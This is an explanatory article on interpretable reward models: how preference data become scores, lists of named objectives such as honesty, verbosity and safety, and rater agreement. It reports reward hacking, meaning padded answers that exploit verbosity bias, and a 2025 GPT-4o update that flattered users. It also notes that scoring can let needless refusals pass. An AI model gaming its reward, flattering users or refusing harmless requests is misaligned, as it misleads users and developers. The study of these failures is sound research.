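# Honesty, verbosity, safety and other interpretable objectives in reward models

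## Reward models and the reasons for splitting their score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers use these scores to train a language model to give better answers, or to pick the best of several answers it has written. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Most reward models return only one number per response. An interpretable reward model builds that number from separate scores for qualities that a person can name, such as honesty, verbosity and safety.

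Developers need reward models because programs can't check the responses to most requests. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, and Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models* that training on such tasks can do without a learned reward. No program can check a letter of condolence, but people can compare two such letters, which is much easier than writing one. Nathan Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting comparisons in *Lecture 8* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

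### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one preferred by a rater, who may be a person or another language model. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other mentions light, "the atmosphere and stuff", and concludes that it is basically just physics. The rater picks the first. Training sets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of such pairs.

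To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response. If the first response has score *a* and the second has score *b*, then

P(first preferred) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If two responses score 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the formula gives the first response a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%, and two equal scores give 50%. Because only the difference matters, a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

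The reward model is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in the training set, the training procedure calculates the probability of the rater's choice from the current scores and assigns a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. In the case above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose the first response and about 1.31 if the rater chose the second. The procedure then adjusts the network to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole set. No one supplies a reason for any choice, so the network has to learn whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, it can learn to reward length. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

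A finished reward model has several uses. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write the quantity that such training maximises as

reward − λ × (distance of the policy from its starting point)

where the number λ sets how strongly training holds the policy back from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. A simpler method is rejection sampling: the policy writes perhaps ten to thirty answers to each prompt, the developer keeps the one with the highest score, and the policy then trains on those winners by ordinary imitation. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy as it is and just returns the top-scoring answer of N to the user. Whichever method a developer chooses, the reward model settles which answer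 counts as better, and any quirk in its scores gets into what users read.

### What one number hides

Lambert lists the factors that go into a reward model's single score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the rating screen. None of these factors can be recovered from a score of 2.0 alone.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named parts, gives the standard example. Suppose 40% of a response's high score is due to its helpfulness and 60% to its length. Anyone who sees this split will suspect the reward model of favouring long answers, which they would have no reason to do if they saw only the total.

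Some invented numbers show how much can go missing. Someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One answer gives the right time in a sentence; another wanders through five paragraphs and is vague about the minutes. Treat the 40 and 60 as multipliers, and score each answer from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on length:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Length | Total at 40/60 | Total at 100/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
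| Short and good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Long and weak | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

At 40/60 the two answers tie, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model predicts that raters would split evenly between them, which is absurd. The fault is obvious from the columns but can't be seen in the two identical totals.

The table also illustrates most of the subject's terms. An objective is a named quality on which a response is scored, in this case helpfulness or length. The list of a response's scores, such as (0.9, 0.2), is its reward vector. The multipliers 0.4 and 0.6 are the weights, and the total, 0.48, is the overall score used to rank responses. Each additional objective adds a term to the sum. Some reward models use the same weights for every prompt, while others, including ArmoRM, have a gating network, a small network that computes the weights from the prompt.

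An ordinary reward model doesn't give separate scores for qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Its network maps text directly to a single number, so researchers can't look up how much weight it gives to length. They can only estimate the effect from outside, for example by making answers longer and seeing how the score changes.

### Verbosity bias and reward hacking

Verbosity bias is the tendency of raters or reward models to score longer responses higher, regardless of quality. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions with human preference labels, gave scores that closely tracked response length. A language model's answers averaged 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before training against that reward model and 230 afterwards.

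A longer answer may be better because it contains more of what the user wanted, which makes length bias hard to isolate. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) address this by holding correctness fixed. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they prepare an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions average 477 words, nearly three times the length of the originals. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. The test can detect a bias for or against long answers. Several recent reward models penalise length after their developers curated the data to remove the preference for long answers.

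Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It happens when training exploits a fault in the scoring, such as verbosity bias. The standard example is longer answers with no more in them, and flattery is another. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that would endorse almost anything a user said. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the model warmly encouraged a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback; the company uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down in training. A thumbs-up is supposed to indicate a useful answer, but people also give it to answers that please them. According to Lambert, the training run had looked healthy on the company's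 metrics, which is typical of reward hacking because the score that developers monitor goes up.

### Inspecting a score and adjusting it

People who want to split the reward usually want to do two things, which they often speak of as one. They want to inspect a score to find out why one response beat another, and they want to adjust it, for instance by making length count for less without changing anything else. In a post about ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues call a reward model "interpretable" if people can inspect it and "debuggable" if people can adjust it. In their example, which combines the two, someone sees that length makes up 60% of the score and then sets helpfulness to 100%.

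In practice either can come without the other. Singhal and colleagues tried adjusting an ordinary reward model by changing its reward to

reward + (1 − length / N) × σ

where N is the greatest length they wanted and σ is a running measure of how much the rewards vary. Answers shorter than N gain a little and longer ones lose. Nobody has to know why the reward model liked long answers in order to apply this correction, and nobody learns why by applying it.

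If the raters who supplied the helpfulness ratings favoured long answers, the helpfulness score will partly reward length. A developer can then inspect every score in the reward vector, set the weight of length to zero, and still end up with a reward that favours long answers, because the preference remains in the helpfulness score.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, observe that research on interpretable rewards has focused mostly on interpretation and diagnosis, with comparatively little on using the parts of a reward to steer models. Adjusting those parts is attractive, they explain, because changing priorities with ordinary preference data generally means collecting new judgments. Developers want specific changes, such as less sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) without making the model less helpful, or fewer needless refusals without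 weakening protection against truly harmful requests. A tutoring assistant might need to put the student's learning ahead of the student's request.

Adjusting a reward affects the policy only after training on the new reward, and the policy is not guaranteed to change in proportion to the weights. The weights do matter in commercial systems. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, a longer account of the GPT‑4o episode, describes training with reward signals from various sources and attributes the resulting behaviour to the choice of signals and their relative weighting.

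### Splitting a reward and explaining a finished one

Much research keeps the single-score reward model and examines afterwards what it rewards. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They search for interpretable features whose activity differs between chosen and rejected responses in safety data. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) presents a method for describing in plain words what training with a given reward model encourages in a policy. Applied to two reward models of different sizes from one family, the method found that training with the larger encouraged active refusal of harmful requests, while training with the smaller encouraged hedging with disclaimers. The scores alone could not have shown this difference.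 Fein and colleagues also correct what they find. They locate a direction in the network's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and remove it before the network computes its score.

Explanations of this kind are hypotheses about a network that computes its score in some other way, and they may be incomplete or mistaken. When a reward is built from parts, the overall score is calculated from those parts, and anyone can check the calculation. This advantage is limited because the calculation can be correct even when a part is mislabelled. For example, a score labelled "honesty" may track a confident tone.

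### Four views and three questions

Researchers disagree about what a reward should be made of, and four views account for most of the disagreement.

- Named objectives with learned weights. The developer fixes a list of objectives in advance, trains the reward model to predict raters' scores on each, and lets further training on preference pairs set the weights. ArmoRM is the usual example.
- One overall score. The developer trains the reward model to predict the overall score directly and asks of it only that it rank responses well.
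- Criteria written for each prompt. A rubric lists what a good answer to this particular prompt should contain, and a judge model, itself a language model, checks the response against each item.
- Components named after training. The reward model contains several scoring components, known as experts, and learns them from preference pairs with no labels for what each should measure. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, name an expert by looking at the prompts for which it receives the most weight, so that one might turn out to be the cooking expert. In a companion paper, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, look instead at pairs of responses in which the expert's contribution differs most between the chosen response and the rejected one.

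Supporters of named objectives and supporters of a single overall score disagree on three questions: whether a score labeled "honesty" measures honesty, whether changing a weight changes the policy as the developer intended and in no other way, and whether splitting the reward leaves less room for reward hacking or only gives the policy more scores to exploit. Supporters of named objectives need good answers to all three, because a wrong label misleads developers who inspect the scores and may well undermine their adjustments too. Supporters of a single score depend less on labels and weights, but they still have to show that their score stays reliable when a policy is trained to maximize it.

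## Which objectives are chosen and what they mean

A developer who wants to build a reward from named objectives first has to choose them. Published lists contain between two and nineteen objectives. Some lists started from a description of what an assistant should be like, and others from whatever ratings people had already collected.

### The main lists

The best-known list of objectives, and one of the shortest, comes from Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. These aims are broad, and someone still has to turn each into instructions that a rater can follow. Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

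Later lists of objectives split helpfulness into several qualities. Zhilin Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, argue that researchers had defined safety thoroughly but had largely stopped asking what makes a response helpful, and trained on whatever raters preferred. A model trained that way can learn that longer responses score higher. Their dataset, HelpSteer, therefore rates about 37,000 responses on overall helpfulness and on four qualities meant to account for it, though they don't claim that the set is complete. They chose correctness and coherence because users can't trust a response without them, complexity because people tend to trust experts, and verbosity because earlier studies had found that raters prefer more detailed answers.

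In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) split quality into four narrow questions for a more practical reason. They asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to rate about 256,000 responses, and they thought narrow questions would be less ambiguous and easier to answer than one broad one.

| List | Objectives | Purpose of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Helpful, honest, harmless | To state broad aims for an assistant |
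| Llama 2 | Helpfulness, safety | To give each aim its own reward model |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | To specify what makes a response helpful, so that models don't settle for length |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | To make rating easier and less ambiguous |
| ArmoRM | Nineteen, from seven datasets | To keep all the detail in existing ratings |

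### ArmoRM's nineteen objectives

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues, a different group from HelpSteer's, assembled ArmoRM's list of objectives from other people's datasets. Developers often convert ratings into preference pairs before training, which makes a pair rated 1 and 5 look the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. The ArmoRM team saw no good reason to discard that detail, so they kept the ratings and made each kind of rating an objective.

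| Source dataset | Objectives in ArmoRM |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | Is safe |
| Prometheus | Score |
| Argilla-Capybara | Overall quality |
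| Argilla-OpenOrca | Judge LM |

An eighth dataset, of mathematics answers, adds ratings but no new name, because it shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following objective.

The list of objectives reflects the available datasets more than a considered view of what makes a good answer. Code has five entries because a dataset with five kinds of code rating was available, while safety and honesty have one each. Helpfulness, complexity and instruction following each appear twice. Four entries (overall score, Prometheus score, overall quality and judge LM) don't name a particular quality, so a developer who finds that one of them raised a response's score learns little about why.

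Wang and colleagues kept near-duplicate objectives separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different raters had scored them by different rules. About 200 contractors in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback. Keeping the objectives separate seems right, but it means that "helpfulness" in ArmoRM always stands for helpfulness as one particular set of raters scored it.

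An objective can also get a large weight on a prompt unrelated to its name. The model's download page, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, lists the three largest weights by magnitude for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest, 0.199, is for code complexity, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains any code. The next two are −0.109 for HelpSteer's verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following.

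### Honesty and truthfulness

*Alignment for Honesty* (2024) notes that people have long debated what honesty means for an AI model. It credits Askell and colleagues, among others, with the view that an honest model is faithful to its own level of knowledge and open about it. The paper's own definition draws on Confucius and says that a model should answer candidly when it knows and humbly admit when it doesn't. Other researchers, including Cui and colleagues, emphasise calibration, which means that the confidence a model expresses should match its accuracy.

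Argilla's *ultrafeedback*, a documentation page from a maker of data-labelling software, reproduces the 1-to-5 scales GPT-4 used to rate responses. The truthfulness scale measures how much of a response is false or made up. A response gets 5 if none of its statements conflict with established facts, the prompt, or one another. The honesty scale measures how well a response's confidence matches its correctness. Signs of doubt include words such as "probably", refusals to answer, and stated percentages. A response with no signs of doubt counts as confident.

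The two ratings can come apart in both directions. Suppose someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell. The date was 9 November 1989, and the scales would give roughly these ratings:

| Answer | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| "9 November 1989." | 5 | 5 |
| "Maybe 9 November 1989? I'm only guessing." | 5 | 4 |
| "I don't know." | 5 | 3 |
| "In 1989. I think on 8 November, but I may be a day out." | 4 | 5 |

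"I don't know" contains nothing false but loses two points for honesty. The last answer loses a point for truthfulness because it gets the day wrong, but it gets full marks for honesty because it flags exactly that detail.

The score of 3 for "I don't know" is hard to reconcile with the other definitions. If the model doesn't know, this is the admission that *Alignment for Honesty* asks for, yet it gets the same score as a confident answer with minor errors. Raters see only the response, not what the model knows, so the scale uses correctness as a proxy for knowledge. A model that guesses correctly and shows no doubt gets a 5. Training on this objective therefore rewards correct, confident answers most and well-placed doubt second. That may be a good goal, but it isn't quite what most people mean by honesty.

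### Correctness and safety

HelpSteer has no honesty objective, and its correctness objective covers more than truth. Wang and colleagues' guidelines require a correct response to make no mistakes and to cover everything in the instruction. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph about blue light and computer screens, and one response just copies the paragraph's opening sentence. The copied sentence agrees with the source, so the response would presumably score well for truthfulness on UltraFeedback's scale. In HelpSteer, it gets 1 out of 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness because it leaves out nearly everything the user wanted.

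Safety is missing from HelpSteer's five objectives as well. The successor dataset, which Zhilin Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2*, does ask raters for a safety verdict, but only as a pass or a fail, and the reward models trained on the dataset predict the same five scores as before. A response fails if it contains

- harmful content, such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material or violence;
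- encouragement of illegal or harmful acts;
- profanity, meaning any curse word at all;
- bias or stereotyping.

In the guidelines' example of a failure, someone asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the response tells them that their body and soul may be tainted.

Safety in this sense depends only on what the response contains. A flat refusal passes even when the request was harmless, because it contains none of the listed material. If a policy refuses too much, only the helpfulness score can reflect it. ArmoRM's safety objective comes from equally coarse labels. BeaverTails labels each response true or false for safety, and Wang and colleagues converted those labels to 1 and 0.

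### Why verbosity is different

For most objectives, such as correctness and coherence, one end of the scale is clearly better than the other. A higher verbosity score, however, is not inherently better or worse. HelpSteer rates verbosity from 0, for the shortest possible reply, to 4, for a lengthy or wordy one. A response can score a 4 because it repeats itself or because it is full of what the guidelines call "rich and insightful detail".

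Raters judge verbosity against what the prompt leads a user to expect, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings. If the question calls for a yes or a no, "yes" is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation is verbose. The rating also does not depend on quality, so a wrong answer can be as succinct as a right one.

Two examples from the HelpSteer2 guidelines show how loosely verbosity and helpfulness are connected. The first is a yes-or-no question on whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence giving the same answer gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. The second is a question about eczema, where a long list of treatments gets 4 for verbosity, the maximum, and 3 for helpfulness.

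The right level of complexity also depends, at least in part, on the reader. The guidelines' scale runs from words a child could follow to the professional language of a lawyer or doctor, and a beginner asking about gravity wants an answer near the bottom of it. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend lower complexity for new learners and different amounts of detail for executives and engineers.

So a developer can't tell from the definition of verbosity whether its weight should be positive or negative. Two teams using the same ratings made opposite choices. The HelpSteer team trained a language model to write responses that match the ratings given in the request, and by default they asked for a 4 on every objective in their list, including verbosity and complexity. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's objectives rose and fell with verbosity, took this as a sign of verbosity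 bias, and subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of them. That correction produces the negative weight in the synonyms example.

### How well HelpSteer's list explains helpfulness

HelpSteer is unusual in that its creators tested their own choice of objectives. They fitted a linear regression, which looks for the multipliers that best predict one rating from the others:

helpfulness ≈ c₀ + c₁ × correctness + c₂ × coherence + c₃ × complexity + c₄ × verbosity

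Together, the four qualities account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness ratings across responses, and each makes a statistically significant contribution. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the four qualities comprehensively describe what makes a response helpful.

Correctness alone explains almost as much of the variance in helpfulness as all four qualities together. Its reported correlation with helpfulness is 0.8525, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one quantity explains by itself, so correctness explains 72.7%. Coherence, complexity and verbosity together add about 0.3 percentage points. With 37,000 responses, even a contribution that small can be statistically significant.

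Part of the strong link between correctness and helpfulness comes from the guidelines. A response that never attempts the task gets 0 for correctness, and one that misses the essence of what the user wanted gets 0 for helpfulness. A response that does one will often do the other. All five ratings of a response also came from one person, so a good or bad general impression could affect all of them. The regression shows, unsurprisingly, that raters who call a response correct and complete usually call it helpful too.

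A second test gives the list more support. HelpSteer retrained its language model several times, leaving out one kind of rating each time, and had GPT-4 grade the results from 1 to 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. The full model scored 7.54. Without correctness it scored 6.92, without verbosity 7.07, without complexity 7.12 and without coherence 7.13. By this measure verbosity matters almost as much as correctness, even though it barely helps to predict helpfulness. Separate labels for length and quality may help the model distinguish between them. GPT-4 may also have marked down the reduced models because they all wrote shorter answers than the full model.

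HelpSteer2 repeats the correlations on new data:

| Objective | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall for coherence to better models. The average coherence rating rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 4, and when nearly every response is coherent, coherence does little to distinguish good responses from bad. Factual accuracy then matters more, which would explain the rise for correctness. They also conclude that raters had become less swayed by complexity and verbosity, and they welcome this because a reward model trained on the data will not learn that long or elaborate answers are helpful in themselves.

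The explanation for coherence is convincing. The one for verbosity is harder to accept, because the responses and prompts changed between the two datasets along with the raters' habits. A single model wrote all the responses in HelpSteer, and they averaged about 500 characters. The responses in HelpSteer2 came from several models and some human writers, and averaged about 1,500 characters. Adding words probably improves a short answer more often than a long one, so verbosity could have lost its connection with helpfulness even if raters had judged as before. The prompts also changed, from business tasks with long reference texts to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

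The correlations reflect the particular batch of responses as much as what people value. Between 2023 and 2024, coherence became less useful for telling responses apart, though it was no less important. A list of objectives based on the faults of one generation of models may therefore include some for faults that the next generation rarely has.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Open Assistant, an earlier dataset rated by volunteers, includes scores for quality, creativity and humour. Wang and colleagues left creativity and humour out of HelpSteer because both suit some tasks, such as writing stories, but add nothing when sorting texts into categories and could do harm in formal business writing. They also cite the correlations with quality in Open Assistant, which are 0.34 for creativity and −0.10 for humour.

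Humour's correlation supports their decision, but creativity's doesn't clearly do so. At 0.34, it is higher than the correlations for complexity and verbosity in HelpSteer, and they kept both. The comparison is rough because the two datasets have different raters and prompts, but it suggests that the correlations alone didn't determine the choice. NVIDIA, where the team worked, wanted a model that was good at tasks such as summarising, rewriting and extracting information, which need little creativity. A company building a tool for novelists would choose different objectives because its model would need more.

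HelpSteer trains its model on both its own labels and the older Open Assistant ratings, with creativity and humour set to 0 by default. The model scored 7.54 on MT Bench, compared with 7.36 for one trained only on HelpSteer labels and 6.9 for one trained only on Open Assistant labels.

The same difficulty affects every fixed list, because what counts as helpful varies with the task. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that judged summaries on accuracy, coverage and coherence, and others that judged long answers to questions on relevance, factuality and completeness. Some researchers conclude from such differences that each prompt needs its own criteria. What counts as helpful may also vary with culture. All of HelpSteer's raters lived in the United States, and its creators say they can't be sure its idea of helpfulness would hold elsewhere.

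New lists of objectives tend to reuse old ratings. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, introduce MRMBench, a test of how much information about six objectives can be found inside a reward model. Five of the objectives come from HelpSteer, along with their 2023 ratings. The sixth, harmlessness, comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades harm on four levels, while BeaverTails uses only safe and unsafe. The finer scale is an improvement because it lets a policy developer treat a mildly rude reply differently from instructions for a crime. However, Huo and colleagues merge levels to get classes of similar size, and the easier version of their test has only two classes, harmful and harmless.

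Neither ArmoRM's nineteen objectives nor MRMBench's six include sycophancy, the fault for which OpenAI withdrew its GPT‑4o update in 2025. Both lists also omit whether a student learned anything, which the developer of a tutoring assistant would most want to reward. To add either objective, a developer would have to define it for raters and then collect ratings of several thousand responses.

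## How responses are scored on each objective

To turn written definitions into scores, people or a language model first rate a large set of responses, and a reward model then learns to predict such ratings for new ones. For example, the full-sentence answer to the yes-or-no question about a pop song in HelpSteer2's guidelines has ratings, each out of 4, of 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity.

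### Human ratings

Raters work from a written description of each point on each scale. On the verbosity scale, a 1 means the response is fairly short but could still lose a few words or details before reaching the bare minimum. A 3 means it is fairly long but has room for more before it becomes fully detailed or starts to ramble. The sentence about the pop song gets a 2 because it is neither wordy nor especially concise. Raters judge the response as a whole, so a very long list is verbose even if every item is brief. They also tick boxes for specific faults, such as missing information or contradictions, and record how confident they are in their ratings.

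In the first HelpSteer dataset, one person rated each response. Zhilin Wang and colleagues used several raters for HelpSteer2, because early trials had persuaded them that agreement between raters was crucial for training. They worked with Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and the procedure ran as follows:

1. Three people rate the response. Each of them rates both responses to the prompt, one after the other.
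2. If their helpfulness ratings differ by more than 2 points, two more people rate it.
3. The team keeps the three sets of ratings that agree best.
4. At least two reviewers check each annotation, and Scale AI removes the work of raters who consistently disagree with everyone else.
5. If the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differ by more than 2 points, the team drops both responses.

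About 1,000 people took part, and each response had 3.41 raters on average. The last filtering step removed about 10% of the responses. In total, filtering excluded roughly half of all annotations and left 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

### How well the raters agree

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. They used the quadratic-weighted version, which counts a disagreement by the square of its size, so that a gap of 4 points weighs sixteen times as much as a gap of 1:

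kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Some of this rise reflects better rating, after the team clarified how the guidelines apply to awkward cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. But some of it comes from discarding responses that raters disagreed on. That is the only change between the second row and the third, and it accounts for about a quarter of the total rise for helpfulness and for correctness. It matters less for the other three objectives because the rule used only helpfulness ratings. Between the first row and the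 second, the team both clarified the instructions and discarded more responses, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. Discarding therefore contributed at least about a quarter of the rise for helpfulness.

Keeping the three closest ratings out of five raises agreement almost automatically. If five people rate a response 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, the closest three ratings are 3, 3 and 4, which no longer show how much the raters disagreed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of taste as well as error, and they describe the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

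Kappa can be read roughly as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters. Coherence has a kappa of 0.43, so more than half of the variation in its ratings comes from the raters. A reward model can't predict which rater a response will get, so it does best by keeping its coherence scores close to the average, and small differences between those scores mean little.

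The reported spread of the coherence ratings implies that two raters typically differed by less than a point, which is no worse than for helpfulness. Agreement on coherence was still low because nearly all the responses were coherent, so a gap of one point is large compared with the real differences between responses.

One result suggests that careful rating improves reward models. The team trained the language model Llama 3 70B on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a 2024 test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first. It scored 66.1% after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2, which has fewer rated responses. The prompts and responses also differed between the datasets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rating procedure.

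### Ratings by GPT-4

UltraFeedback has no human raters. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and a pool of 17 language models, and for each prompt they drew four models at random to write responses. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty, so that the responses would vary more. GPT-4 then rated them, one objective at a time:

1. GPT-4 receives the prompt, all four responses, and a description of each point on a scale from 1 to 5.
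2. It gives each response a rating and a short rationale.
3. The process repeats for the next objective, until every response has four ratings.

GPT-4 received all four responses in one request so that it would apply the same standard to each. It also wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10, using a separate request for each one.

In one published example of instruction-following ratings, a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. The shortest answer, at under 50 words, gets a 3, the next shortest gets a 4, and the two longest get a 5. GPT-4 explains the two lower ratings by saying the answers give too little detail about the factors involved, but the user asked only for the consensus. The scale covers the goal of the task and any restrictions on it, and neither calls for a list of factors. GPT-4 seems to have rewarded length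 here when scoring instruction following, though one example can't establish a verbosity bias in the dataset.

In the HelpSteer paper, Zhilin Wang and colleagues gave two reasons for not using GPT-4's ratings. They found the ratings hard to trust, especially when no human had checked them, because GPT-4's biases as a rater were poorly understood. OpenAI's terms also barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, so a company that trained on GPT-4's ratings risked a lawsuit.

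Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against those of three students, who compared 400 pairs of responses, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, and chose a winner or declared a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time.

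So GPT-4 judged overall quality about as consistently as the students did. But the students didn't check GPT-4's four separate ratings, such as the one for honesty, and a reward model with named objectives learns from ratings of this kind. HelpSteer's first objection therefore still applies to the individual objectives.

Some evidence suggests that asking narrow questions helps. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four narrow ratings and another on the overall scores, with the same additional datasets for both. Across four sets of human preferences, the first was right 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. Most of the difference came from one set, WebGPT (65.2% against 62.0%). The team points out that the narrow ratings had another advantage, because GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it gave them but gave the overall scores one response at a time.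 Either difference could explain the result.

### Single ratings and preference pairs

When a prompt has many responses, rating each one takes less work than comparing every pair. Four responses need four ratings but six comparisons, and ten need ten ratings but 45 comparisons. HelpSteer gives this as its reason for rating each response independently. HelpSteer2 moved partway back towards comparison by having raters score the two responses to a prompt in succession, though still with absolute ratings. It reports that this gave better-calibrated scores.

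Ratings also contain more information than preference pairs. A pair doesn't record how far apart the two ratings were, which was the ArmoRM team's objection to using pairs. Ties are lost too. When the HelpSteer2 team converted their training data into preference pairs, they had to discard every pair with equal helpfulness ratings, which left 7,221 of about 10,100. A model trained on the ratings can still learn from the discarded pairs.

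Preference pairs can in principle show how much better one response is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 98% of the time if they differ by 4. With enough votes on the same two responses, the share of votes would show the difference in scores. But Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical response in preference data for reward models appears in just one comparison, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, had over 26,000 comparisons for each of its 130 models. A reward model has to make up for the missing votes by generalising from similar responses.

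A further problem is that Bradley–Terry scores have no common zero point across prompts. Take any reward model and add an amount *f* that depends only on the prompt:

new score(prompt, response) = old score(prompt, response) + f(prompt)

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so *f* cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about boiling an egg, while leaving the scores of answers about the blue sky unchanged, would not change the training penalty. A score of 4 on one prompt therefore needn't indicate a better response than a score of 2 on another.

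Whether this matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling compares answers to a single prompt, so the extra amount cancels again. It doesn't cancel in reinforcement learning if the developer subtracts the same average from every reward, as the HelpSteer2 team did. They argue that such offsets make training harder, and that regression reward models, which learn to predict ratings, avoid them because one scale applies to every prompt. That holds only to the extent that raters use the scale the same way for every prompt. Verbosity ratings, for instance, depend on what the prompt calls for, so responses to two different prompts can get the same score but differ greatly in length.

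Sun and colleagues argue that a developer who only wants to find the best response needs scores in the right order, so any stretching of the scale that preserves the order is acceptable. This holds for a single overall score but not for a reward vector. If one response is far more honest and slightly less helpful than another, the size of each gap affects which response has the higher weighted sum. Stretching the helpfulness scale could reverse the result without changing the order on either objective. Absolute ratings are therefore more useful to developers who plan to add scores across objectives.

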